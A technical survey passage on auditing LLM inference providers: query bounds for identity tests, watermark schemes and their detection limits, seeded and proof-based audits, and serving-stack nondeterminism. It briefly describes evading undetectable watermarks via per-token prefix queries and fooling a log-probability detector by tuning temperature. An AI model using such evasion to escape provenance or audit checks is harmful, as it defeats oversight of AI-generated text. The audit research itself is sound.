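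Averaging out moderate noise takes relatively few extra queries. At σ = 0.019, a level that Price and colleagues measured on one widely used inference program, a probability of 0.50 is typically reported as 0.49 or 0.51. For 500 tokens and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 59,000 queries, compared with 50,000 without noise. The noise term is the larger one only when n exceeds 1/σ², or about 2,800 tokens. If the tester doesn't average out the noise, it makes the estimated distance too large, so even a model compared with itself seems to differ.

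The table compares the methods for n = 500, K = 20, m = 151,643 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An identity test that uses only finished texts would need about 10³²⁷ of them in the worst case.

| Access to both models | Method | Queries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix samples | Kumar and colleagues | n³m/ε⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Prefix samples | Price and colleagues | n²K/ε² | 5 × 10⁸ |
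| Noisy probabilities, σ = 0.019 | Price and colleagues | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | 59,000 |
| Exact probabilities | Price and colleagues | n/ε² | 50,000 |

Much of the improvement in the second row comes from replacing the vocabulary of 151,643 tokens with the 20 that can appear. The multilevel method also needs fewer queries for binary strings, where this replacement makes no difference. For 100 bits at ε = 0.1, the first equivalence test with subcube conditions, by Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty, needed about n⁵/ε⁵ queries, or 10¹⁵. Kumar and colleagues reduced this to 10¹¹ and also made the test tolerant. Adar's approach needs n²/ε⁴, or 10⁸, and the multilevel method needs about 2 million.

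### The remaining factor of n

The upper and lower bounds match for exact probabilities but differ by a factor of n for prefix samples. Price and colleagues use a construction they call *rare escape* to prove that every method needs at least on the order of nK/(ε² log K) prefix samples.

The proof begins with two distributions A and B over K − 1 symbols. Jiao, Han and Weissman had shown that estimating the TV between two such distributions can take on the order of K/(ε² log K) ordinary samples. Price and colleagues build A and B into two language models. At each step, each model writes a "stay" token with probability 1 − 1/n. With probability 1/n it escapes by writing a symbol, drawn from A in one model and from B in the other. After escaping, it writes only "stay" tokens until the end.

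At least 63% of complete texts contain an escape, so the TV distance between the two models is at least 63% of the TV distance between A and B. A good estimate of the first distance therefore gives a good estimate of the second. But a prefix query produces a useful symbol only once in n attempts on average, and queries after an escape give no information, so the tester needs n times as many prefix queries as it would need ordinary samples from A and B.

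The argument also works for noisy probabilities. A noisy probability with relative variance σ² is no more informative than the average of about K/σ² sampled tokens, so the bound becomes nσ²/(ε² log K). The lower bound of n/ε² for exact probabilities also applies.

For 500 tokens, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound for prefix samples is about a million queries, ignoring the logarithmic factor, and the best known method needs 500 times as many. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the number actually required. Adar's lower bound suggests that a method using far fewer than n² queries must avoid estimating the probabilities of individual texts, since even one such estimate takes on the order of n² queries.

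## The effect of secret keys, shared seeds and limited computation

The bounds so far on the number of samples assume that the tester has unlimited computing time and never sees the random numbers behind the source's choices. A tester with limited computing power may be unable to distinguish two sources that are almost as far apart as possible. If the tester knows the random numbers, a single reply is sometimes enough to recognize a source.

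### Distributions that no efficient test separates

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose a generator turns a secret 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ strings, while a uniform source can produce any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A uniform string is among the generator's possible outputs with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁷², so the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is almost exactly 1, and a single sample is enough to tell them apart.

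However, the tester has to find out whether the string is on the list. Trying every seed would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion seeds per second, and for a good generator, nobody knows a method fast enough to be practical.

Two sources are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient test accepts them with almost the same probability. "Efficient" means the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the seed, and "almost the same" means the gap between the two probabilities shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. Without the limit on running time, the largest gap would be the TV. When both sources are easy to simulate, N samples multiply the best gap by at most about N, so it stays negligible for any number of samples an efficient test can read. All this rests on the standard but unproved cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute and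 hard to reverse.

### What next-token training guarantees

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a result of this kind for trained language models. Each test reads a real document up to some point and then k more tokens, which are either the document's own next k tokens or k tokens generated by the model. A test's *advantage* is the difference between its probabilities of answering yes in the two cases, averaged over all positions in the document. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads text one token at a time and keeps a working memory. The theorem covers every test that an RNN with at most ℓ nodes can carry out within a set running time.

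The training procedure minimizes the average next-token loss for an RNN of one size, then for a slightly larger one. It keeps the smaller network if the larger one improves the loss by less than ε²/(4k), and otherwise tries larger sizes. With probability at least 0.9, two sizes are enough, and no test in the class has an advantage above ε against the resulting model. The model needs on the order of k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ nodes, regardless of document length. For k = 10, ε = 0.1 and tests of ℓ = 1,000 nodes, that is about a billion nodes, ignoring constants.

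The proof uses any successful test to improve the model. If a test has advantage α, lowering the model's probability for the continuations that the test flags reduces the loss per token by at least α²/(4k). The model and the test together fit inside a slightly larger network. So if training a slightly larger network barely reduces the loss, no test small enough to fit in that network alongside the model has a large advantage. Training doesn't require specifying the test in advance.

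The bound on the model's running time is far worse. It grows like (k·2ᵏ)^(k/ε²), which is already about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ in the example. Cao and Vempala give a document beginning "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" as a case where fast models must fail. The document's writer could have chosen the primes first and multiplied them, and a test can check the answer by multiplying. But a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, which is probably infeasible for large enough numbers.

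The theorem also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss at each size, and it covers RNNs, not transformers. In addition, ε is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Using a test with an advantage just under 0.1 is like telling apart the coins that land heads 45% and 55% of the time, so the test would be reliable with about 660 independent windows of text.

More importantly for a buyer, the theorem does not cover testers who can read the model's probabilities. The trained network it guarantees is larger than any test in the class, so the class excludes a likelihood-ratio test that runs the network. Two models trained on the same text could both satisfy the theorem, in which case no small test could reliably distinguish their outputs. Someone who could compute both models' probabilities might still tell them apart from a few long replies.

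### A watermark, step by step

Anyone who knows the seed of a pseudorandom generator can recognize its output immediately by running the generator and comparing the results. Statistical watermarks use this fact. A developer generates text using pseudorandom numbers derived from a secret key, so that the key holder can recognize the text and nobody else notices anything unusual.

Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, describes a scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022:

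1. Before each token, the program feeds the secret key and the last few tokens into a hash function, which produces a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The program picks the token with the largest value of p/(−ln U), where p is the model's probability for that token.
3. The detector later recomputes the number V that belonged to each token in the text, and adds up the scores ln(1/(1 − V)). A high total indicates the watermark.

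If the numbers are truly random, step 2 picks each token with exactly its probability p. Suppose the key assigns 0.4 to "very" (p = 0.7) and 0.8 to "quite" (p = 0.3), the first words in the weather example. Step 2 then gives them values of 0.76 and 1.34, so the model writes "quite", and the detector later gives it a score of 1.61.

The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. Text written without the key has an average score of 1 per token. The watermark raises the average because tokens with high numbers are chosen more often. The average is 1.5 where two tokens are equally likely, but it stays at 1 where only one token is possible, because the numbers can't affect the choice. If every token in a text is a choice between two equally likely options, detection takes about 240 tokens for a false-alarm rate of one in a million and a miss rate of 1%.

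### How many tokens a key-holder needs

The number of tokens needed depends on the average entropy per token, H. Entropy is measured here with natural logarithms, so a choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. Aaronson showed that his test needs on the order of log(1/δ)/H² tokens. Lattimore proved that any scheme that leaves each token's distribution unchanged needs at least log(1/(4δ))/H tokens, even if the detector knows the model. The table sets δ, the allowed error probability, to one in a million for both kinds of error.

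| Entropy per token | Aaronson's test, up to a constant | Lower bound for any such scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 29 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 1,400 | 124 |
| 0.01 | 138,000 | 1,240 |

*Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that on the order of log(1/H)/H tokens are necessary and sufficient when tokens are drawn independently from the same distribution. Lattimore gets close to 1/H in some cases by changing only the score in step 3. An unlikely token is chosen only if its number is very close to 1, so the new score gives much more weight to such numbers. It did better than Aaronson's score on artificial examples designed to suit it, but slightly worse on real language.

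It also helps to know where in the text the entropy is. Suppose that 1% of the tokens are choices between two equally likely options and the rest are forced. A detector that adds up all the scores needs about two million tokens for the error rates above, because the forced tokens add only noise. A detector that uses even a rough model to identify and skip the forced tokens needs about 24,000 tokens in total.

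The best possible watermark for a whole reply follows from a simple argument. If the false-alarm rate must be at most α for every text written without the key, at most a share α of the possible keys can flag any particular text. However often the model writes that text, it can therefore contribute at most α to the detection rate. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, prove that the lowest possible miss rate, if the watermark leaves the distribution of texts unchanged, is

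Σₓ max(0, P(x) − α),

and that suitable schemes reach it, at least in principle. For the four weather replies and α = 1%, this is 0.96, so no such watermark can catch more than 4% of them. If a reply is equally likely to be any of a million texts, the formula gives a miss rate of zero at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. One reply is then enough for the key-holder, although an identity test on a reference with the same 20 bits of entropy needs about 100,000 at ε = 0.1.

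Editing the text weakens the evidence, more for some watermarks than for others. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) studies a watermark developed to comply with European Union rules on labeling AI content. textGrain's key controls only part of the model's randomness, which makes repetitive replies less common. Let s be the share of n tokens that survive editing with the watermark intact, and u the probability that a token is not the most likely one. For long texts, Aaronson's watermark is detectable if s²·u·n is large, but the basic version of textGrain requires s²·u²·n to be large. For 10,000 unedited tokens with u = 0.01, the first quantity is 100 and the second is 1.

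### Hiding the watermark from everyone else

A tester without the key can exploit a weakness in Aaronson's scheme. The same few preceding tokens always produce the same numbers, so the model tends to repeat its answer when asked the same question again, whereas ordinary sampling would produce varied answers.

Using fresh random numbers for every token removes this problem. Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, color a random half of the vocabulary green and the other half red before each token. They pair green and red tokens by rank and shift probability from the red token in each pair to the green one. The key-holder checks whether the text contains too many green tokens. Averaged over all colorings, every token keeps its original probability, so without the key the TV from the original model is zero, and no amount of computing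 power can reveal the watermark. For text made up of choices between two equally likely tokens, their general theorem guarantees detection at the same error rates as before after about 110,000 tokens. That number is large mostly because the proof uses a cautious constant of 1/20, and a direct calculation gives about 275 tokens.

The drawback is that the key grows with every token the model ever writes. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) uses a short key with a *pseudorandom function*, a keyed function whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random numbers. Tokens are first rewritten as bits. The model uses real randomness to write the beginning of each reply, until this opening contains enough entropy that it will almost certainly never occur again. The function then combines the key with the opening to produce a new number for each later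 bit, and the model writes 1 if the number is at most the probability of a 1. The text doesn't show where the opening ends, so the detector tries every possible endpoint.

Christ and colleagues prove that no efficient test without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even if it can query both with any prompts. Yet once the key is fixed, each opening can lead to only one continuation. This rules out almost all the long replies that the original model could write, and the TV between the two models is close to 1. As with the pseudorandom generator, finding the difference could require trying every key.

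Detection requires a reply of L bits to contain entropy on the order of λ√L, where λ is the length of the key. If entropy accumulates at a steady rate h per bit, L must be at least on the order of λ²/h², which is the same dependence on entropy as in Aaronson's test. Very predictable replies can't carry an undetectable watermark. If a model gives the same answer half the time, a tester would soon notice any substantial change in how often that answer appears.

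A user can evade these watermarks by building the whole reply from prefix queries, one token at a time. Christ and colleagues prove that, for any undetectable watermark, the resulting text is practically indistinguishable from the original model's. The attack takes one request per token.

### Checking a reply with a shared seed

A buyer can use the same idea openly if the service lets customers choose the random seed. Many inference programs, including vLLM, already pick tokens by a rule equivalent to step 2 of Aaronson's scheme, using random numbers generated from a seed. A buyer with the reference model's weights can regenerate those numbers and work out which token the model should have picked.

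With a shared seed, the reference model and the substitute in the weather example choose different first words in 20% of requests. If the calculations were exact, one mismatch would prove that something was wrong, and 21 requests would give a 99% chance of finding one. Without the seed, the likelihood-ratio guarantee for first words requires about 216 requests. The difference is greater for partial substitution, because the number of requests grows as 1/ρ with the seed and as 1/ρ² without it. At ρ = 0.1, the check needs 228 requests with the seed and about 20,000 without it.

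In practice, small rounding differences between machines sometimes change the winning token. If that happens in 2% of honest replies, a 10% substitution raises the mismatch rate only from 2% to about 4%, and the buyer needs roughly 2,700 requests. As ρ shrinks, the number of requests again grows as 1/ρ².

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) applies a check of this kind to real models. The verifier runs the returned text through the reference model in a single pass, so one mismatch doesn't cause others later in the text. More than 98% of tokens match the reference model's choice exactly. For the rest, the score measures how far the returned token fell below that choice, up to a cap, because rounding usually changes the choice only when the top candidates are close.

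The method detected models stored at 4-bit precision within 300 output tokens, with an AUROC above 0.999. Detecting a lower-precision key-value cache (the model's stored intermediate results) took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because more than 95% of tokens can still match when the deviation is minor. For one Qwen3 model, the basic score couldn't reliably separate a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest comparison set mixed different hardware, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the provider and verifier used the same setup.

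A shared seed also makes cheating harder. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a degraded model until its text had the same average log-probability as honest text. A detector based on that average then performed near chance, but the seeded check still worked.

Providers have to accept a seed and disclose how they turn it into random numbers. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so a buyer can run the check today without a seed. A dishonest provider could then use the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

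### Auditing a closed model with proofs

A buyer can't rerun a model whose weights are secret. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the provider to prove its work on a few randomly chosen requests. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the model without revealing it. With every reply, the provider commits to the scores from which it chose the tokens. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the reply, when it is too late for the provider to switch models.

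The proof compares the committed scores with those the committed model would produce for the same tokens at full precision. The auditor flags a request if too many tokens have next-token probabilities that are far from the full-precision ones in total variation distance. In the experiments, this test flagged between 42% and 99% of requests answered by a smaller model from the same family, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of requests when the provider lowered the numerical precision from 16 to 8 bits.

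Even a low detection rate is useful if false alarms are rare enough. If the provider cheats on a fraction ρ of requests and the audit catches each such request with probability d, all N audits miss with probability (1 − ρd)^N. For a 95% chance of at least one detection,

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ρd).

With d = 1% and every request affected, this gives about 300 audits. Guo and colleagues get about 3,000 because they assume that the provider cheats on 10% of requests. For the smaller-model substitution that was hardest to detect, d = 42%, which gives 6 audits if every request is affected and 70 if 10% are.

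The false-alarm rate is less certain. None of the thousands of honest requests triggered a flag, so Guo and colleagues extrapolated from the most extreme honest scores and estimated the rate at no more than one in 100,000. At that rate, 3,000 audits of an honest provider would produce at least one false flag about 3% of the time. They therefore suggest tolerating up to three flags in each day's 3,000 audits. With ρ = 10% and d = 1%, the provider would exceed that limit on about 35% of days, and its chance of staying within it every day for a month would be about two in a million.

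The commitment shows that the provider keeps using one model, but someone still has to establish that it is the advertised one. Recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less. Producing the proofs took the prototype 400 to 900 times as long as generating the reply. It did this inside a secure area of an Intel processor, so the auditor has to trust the hardware. Purely cryptographic proofs remove that requirement, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove a single 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, after about 23 days of preparing commitments.

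## Controlled experiments that use the model's probabilities

Seeds and proofs require the provider's cooperation. Probabilities are easier to get, at least for the reference model, and several research groups have tested how well they can be used to identify a text's source. The researchers ran the models themselves, so they knew the source of every text and could count a test's errors.

### Sorting programs by their probability

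Canonne and colleagues built a tool called Anubis for their attribution problem, in which a tester has a set of computer programs and asks whether most of them came from a given model. Anubis uses the reference model's probabilities but not the source's. It works in four steps:

1. Draw as many new programs from the reference model as the set contains.
2. Compute every program's probability under the reference model and sort both collections into buckets. One bucket holds programs with probabilities between ½ and 1, the next those between ¼ and ½, and so on, with a last bucket for everything below a cutoff.
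3. In the *global test*, add up each collection's shares bucket by bucket, and reject if the two running totals ever differ by more than a threshold.
4. In the *local test*, compare how often each individual program in a bucket appears in the two collections.

In the weather example, "very warm" has a probability of 0.56 and is alone in its bucket. The other three replies, with probabilities of 0.14 or 0.15, share a second bucket. The global test detects the substitute because only 30% of its replies fall in the first bucket. If a source wrote "quite cold" 30% of the time and never wrote "quite warm", but otherwise matched the reference, each bucket would receive the same share of replies as under the reference, so only the local test could find the difference.

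The local test works only if programs repeat. It adds up the same per-program terms as the optimal equivalence test, and a program that appears only once contributes exactly 0. Two collections of 2,000 programs each contain about 8 million pairs. If the model chooses evenly among a million programs, about eight pairs match. If it chooses evenly among a billion, the chance of a match is below 1%, so the verdict depends entirely on the global test.

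The global test reduces each program to one number, its log-probability rounded to a whole bit. The test is almost the same as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two sets of numbers, and the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the number of possible programs. A gap of about 4 percentage points is significant at the 5% level with 2,000 programs in each collection, rising to about 9 points with 500. The test can therefore detect a source whose programs are typically more or less probable under the reference model than the model's own programs. It has no power against the sources behind the √k bound, which only move probability between equally likely texts.

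For this reason, the theorem behind Anubis still contains √k. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √k is about 10¹¹⁷ for programs of 50 tokens, while the experiments used at most 2,000 programs at a time. The theorem also requires a reference so close to uniform that two samples match with probability at most 2/k, which rules out any model that writes one particular program 1% of the time. The tolerance it allows also shrinks as the number of buckets grows, and programs of 50 tokens need about 780 buckets. The theorem therefore does little to explain why Anubis works in practice.

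### Several token sequences for one text

Anubis needs the probability of a text, but a model assigns probabilities to token sequences, and several sequences can produce the same text. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "a!=b" into three tokens, including "!=", but the model could also write "!" and "=" as separate tokens. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that produce it. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

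The probability of the standard token sequence is usually a good approximation of the text's total probability. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that ignoring other tokenizations changes the log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases, though by more in texts with long, complex words. For a program with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, a 0.5% error in the log-likelihood is one bit, enough to move the program by one bucket. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) finds that much of the remaining probability belongs to sequences nearly identical to the standard one.

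Anubis adds some of these alternatives by searching for pairs of tokens that spell the same piece of text. With 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion pairs to check, and a search of triples would have to check 125 trillion. Canonne and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on the text's probability, but their printed formula counts the standard sequence twice for a text of four tokens and about 2 × 10²⁰ times for a text of 100.

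This error cannot by itself cause false alarms. Anubis scores both collections with the same formula, so if both came from the reference model, their scores follow the same distribution, whatever the formula. The error can only reduce the test's power.

### Anubis on Python problems

The experiments used HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python problems. For each problem, Canonne and colleagues collected 2,000 programs from each of three models: DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters, CodeGemma with 2 billion and Stable Code with 3 billion. DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma each served in turn as the reference model. The researchers mixed the reference model's programs with Stable Code's, varying the share of each in steps of 10%, and measured how well Anubis distinguished sets with a high share of reference programs from sets with a low share.

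The AUROC was above 0.9 when the high share was at least 90% and the low share was between 10% and 30%. It fell as the two shares moved closer together. The paper reports at least 80% reliability in distinguishing sets with many reference programs from sets with none when each set had 1,000 programs instead of 2,000.

Anubis clearly outperformed DetectGPT, a 2023 detector that makes small changes to a text and measures how much they lower its probability. The comparison is weak, however, because DetectGPT judges single texts and the researchers had to combine its scores across each set. DetectGPT also assumes that a model's own texts are at local peaks of probability and other texts are not. Canonne and colleagues point out that the strict rules of a programming language probably put code from any model near a peak. Comparing the two collections' average log-probabilities would have been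 a more useful baseline, because it would show whether the buckets and the local test add anything. The paper also doesn't separate the contributions of the global and local tests.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Anubis treats the reference model's probabilities as fixed numbers, but on real hardware they vary from one run to the next. Graphics processors (GPUs) round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A server handles many requests together in a *batch*, and the other requests can change the order of the calculations.

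Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on multiple-choice exam questions. They ran each question 50 times alongside other requests, on four types of GPU, and compared the probabilities up to the point where the generated texts diverged. Most of the ten most likely candidates for each token had probabilities close to zero that barely changed. For about 1% of the candidates, the probability varied by as much as 0.05 over the 50 runs. The variation increased with batch size but was similar across models and GPUs.

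Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more than those near 0 or 1. The scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from softmax. If a token's score changes by a small amount d, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)·d, which is largest at p = ½ and approaches 0 as p nears 0 or 1. But a likelihood ratio depends on the relative change, (1 − p)·d, which is largest for improbable tokens. Very small changes in these tokens' probabilities can therefore still matter when a tester multiplies the probabilities along a text.

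The number format also matters. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the instability in tests on two and four GPUs was about 5 to 11 times larger with BF16 than with FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds more finely.

### Two serving programs, one set of weights

Price and colleagues measured how much such differences add up over a whole text. They ran identical weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, in two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. With each program, they generated 512 texts of exactly 500 tokens from a prompt asking for a story about a robot learning to paint. They sampled at temperature 1 from the 20 most likely tokens at each step. They estimated the TV between the two programs' texts to be 0.586.

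This distance is surprisingly large. Someone who knew both programs' exact probabilities could tell from a single story which program wrote it about 79% of the time. A likelihood-ratio test would need at most 27 stories to bring the sum of its two error rates down to 1%. A provider who uses a completely different model for 10% of requests is at most 0.1 from the reference in TV. On texts of this length, a test that tolerates enough TV distance to accept both serving programs would therefore also have to accept that provider.

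About half of the distance comes from small differences in probability. The log-probabilities that the two programs gave to the same token differed with a standard deviation of 0.051, or about 5%. If the differences are independent, their sum over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.051 × √500 = 1.14, so one program typically gives a text about three times the probability that the other does. For a bell curve of that width, the TV is about 0.43. This is close to the measured value, as texts that both programs could write contributed 0.42 each on average.

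The other half comes from *support mismatch*, where a text is possible under one program but impossible under the other. If two tokens are nearly tied for 20th place, each program may keep a different one. A text is impossible under a program if it contains even one token that the program excludes. This happened in 29% of the texts. About one such token in 1,500 is enough to produce that share.

Each of these texts contributes its maximum of 1 to the TV estimate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite, because it averages the logarithm of a ratio whose denominator is now zero. Keeping more tokens at each step makes mismatches rarer, as Price and colleagues found when they repeated the experiment with other cutoffs:

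| Tokens kept at each step | Estimated TV | Part from support mismatch | Part from differing probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The distance also depends on what the model writes. Across six prompts, it ranged from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story. The model was more confident when writing code, where the chosen tokens had an average probability of 0.70, compared with 0.54 in the story. On both prompts, the log-probability of a token with probability p typically differed by about 0.09·(1 − p) between the two programs. The softmax function produces this pattern if the programs' scores differ by about 0.09 regardless of the token. Price and colleagues checked this pattern on only these two prompts and treat the explanation as a suggestion.

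### Scoring a text without distorting the result

These measurements require the probability that each program would have given to every token while generating the text. Both programs have a built-in function for scoring a finished text, but it processes the whole text at once, and its calculations differ from those used in generation. SGLang's function assigned zero probability to 37% of SGLang's own texts, compared with 0.6% for vLLM. Using these functions would have changed the estimated distance from 0.586 to 0.550.

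Price and colleagues used *replay scoring* instead. The program generates text normally, but at each step the researchers record its probabilities and then replace its chosen token with the next token of the text they are scoring. With this method, neither program assigned a probability of zero to any of its own texts in the main experiment.

Replay scoring also made it possible to change the batch size while keeping the texts the same. The estimate was 0.363 with batches of 256 and 0.423 with batches of 1,024, compared with 0.586 for the original batch of 512. The paper's main text attributes the drop to batch size alone, but the two lower estimates also kept 100 tokens at each step instead of 20, and the table shows that this lowers the distance by itself. The 0.45 in the table's last row is a fairer comparison, though not an exact one, because the programs wrote new texts for it. The effect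 of batch size is therefore probably much smaller than the paper suggests. Because the texts came from the original batches, 0.363 and 0.423 also don't measure the distance between what the two programs would write in the new batches.

The text length for which the programs were configured also affected the result. In another run, the researchers configured both programs for texts of 2,000 tokens. SGLang then reserved so much memory for each text that it could not process all 512 together. Its batches therefore differed between writing and scoring, and by the 500th token it had scored 19% of its own texts as impossible. The estimate was 0.541 at 500 tokens and 0.677 at 2,000 tokens, but part of the latter reflects the inconsistency between SGLang's writing and scoring.

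Testers also have to average out noise in the probabilities they read from the model. The error measured for vLLM in batches of 256 is 1.9% per token. If errors of this size are independent, two readings of the probability of the same 500-token text typically differ by a factor of 1.8, and the estimated TV distance between the program and itself is about 0.22 instead of 0. Averaging 16 readings of every token reduces this estimate to about 0.06.

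Price and colleagues demonstrated the effect on different versions of the code for attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. They compared two versions that were the same code under different names, and another two whose code differed. A single reading could not distinguish the two pairs, because the probabilities differed by similar amounts in both. As they averaged more readings, the distance between the identical versions fell to the level expected from noise, while the distance between the different versions settled at a positive value.

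The multilevel method, which combines many rough estimates with a few precise ones, helped less on real models than one might expect from its theory. On texts of 2,000 tokens, it reduced queries by a factor of about 1.3 compared with using the best fixed number of repeats, chosen in hindsight. On an artificial example with little noise, it matched the accuracy of 256 repeats with about a seventh of the queries.

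The measurement failed without access to probabilities. Price and colleagues estimated each token's probability from 250,000 sampled tokens per text, or 500 at each position, and got a distance of 0.16 instead of 0.586. The least likely token in a typical text has a probability of about 0.0008, so 500 samples will probably miss it. When the samples from both programs miss a token, the text's estimated probability is zero under both, so it adds nothing to the estimated distance.

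### Tracking a model through one token

A tester who only wants to know whether a service has changed can compare first-token probabilities instead of measuring the distance between whole texts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends the letter "x" and reads the list of log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. The tester does this ten times on one date and ten times on another. For each token that appears in any list, the tester averages its log-probability over each set of ten, substituting a list's lowest value when the token is missing from that list. The test statistic is the absolute difference between a token's two averages, averaged over all the tokens.

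A *permutation test* then shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The tester repeatedly shuffles the 20 replies, divides them into two new sets of ten and recomputes the statistic. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the tester reports a change at the 5% level.

The test needs so few replies because a log-probability contains far more information than a sampled token. Suppose a change to the model raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51. A tester who sees only sampled tokens needs about 66,000 of them to detect the change with error rates that sum to 1%. If each reading of the log-probability has a random error of 1.9%, about 25 readings are enough.

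To measure sensitivity, the researchers created TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered versions of each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some versions further on 1 to 512 real conversations, removed 0.1% to 100% of the weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They imitated a busy server by mixing the test prompts with unrelated requests. The table compares log-probability tracking with two methods that use only text. Here, a method "detects" a change if its AUROC is at least 0.9.

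| Method | Overall AUROC | Tokens per test | Smallest share of removed weights detected | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 48 | 0.1% | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 220,000 | 6% | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | 49,000 | 50% | $146 |

Tracking also detected a single step of ordinary training on one conversation. Its overall advantage over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, so its clearest benefits are lower cost and sensitivity to the smallest changes. The yearly costs assume one reply per prompt each hour. A complete new test of 20 requests every hour would cost about $2.80 a year instead of $0.14.

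All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of training that uses fewer computing resources because it adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary training, so the number of training steps is a poor measure of how hard a change is to detect.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with even smaller changes in a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, and found that a new text-only test performed nearly as well as log-probability tracking.

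TinyChange does not include the case where a provider substitutes a model on only some requests. Suppose one of the ten later replies comes from a very different model. Its log-probabilities stand out, but every shuffle puts that reply in one set or the other and gives a similar difference, so the permutation test does not give a significant result. About five of the ten replies must come from the substitute before the result is significant at the 5% level. At ρ = 0.1, the chance of that is about 0.2%. Comparing the statistic with its usual size in earlier tests without substitution avoids this problem, because a single odd reply then counts as evidence.

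Tracking also can't detect a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as an adjustment that makes long replies end sooner. And it can't distinguish a new model from new serving software, since both can shift the probabilities.

### Small models and few prompts

The buyer of Qwen3.8-27B wants to check a much larger model than most of these experiments used. Rounding noise seems to depend little on model size. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in four Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. But they ran each model on a single GPU, and splitting a large model across several GPUs can introduce further variation. The distance of 0.586 comes from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. If a larger model is more confident about its next tokens, the pattern in Price and colleagues' data suggests a smaller distance, but they did not measure one.

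In the tracking experiments, 16 prompts of different lengths gave nearly the same accuracy, so a one-letter prompt may be enough to detect a change in the weights. The choice of prompt mattered more for the distance between whole texts, which varied by more than half from one prompt to another when both serving programs used the same weights. Six prompts are therefore too few to estimate an average over everything customers might ask.

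A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a test is practical. Testing a service every hour takes 8,760 tests a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. An AUROC of 0.915 doesn't show how many real changes the test would catch at a much lower false-alarm rate.

In TinyChange, the honest and altered samples came from the same serving program. But a buyer often compares their own copy of the model with a service that uses different software or hardware. The experiment with vLLM and SGLang shows that a test can then confuse legitimate choices with substitution, as *API-TAIL* warns, even when the weights and sampling settings are identical.

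## Controlled experiments that use only the returned text

Many services return no log-probabilities, and a dishonest provider could fake them. The tests in this section need only the text of the service's replies. Because long texts almost never repeat, each test compares a few features of the replies, such as the token at each position or how typical the words are of the reference model. This avoids the extremely large worst-case bounds on the number of samples, but a test can detect only differences that change the features it compares.

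### Counting matching positions

The test by Gao and colleagues uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance that compares how similar texts are within and between two sources. A function k, called a *kernel*, scores the similarity of two texts. If x and x′ are independent replies from the reference model, and y and y′ are independent replies from the service, then

MMD = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

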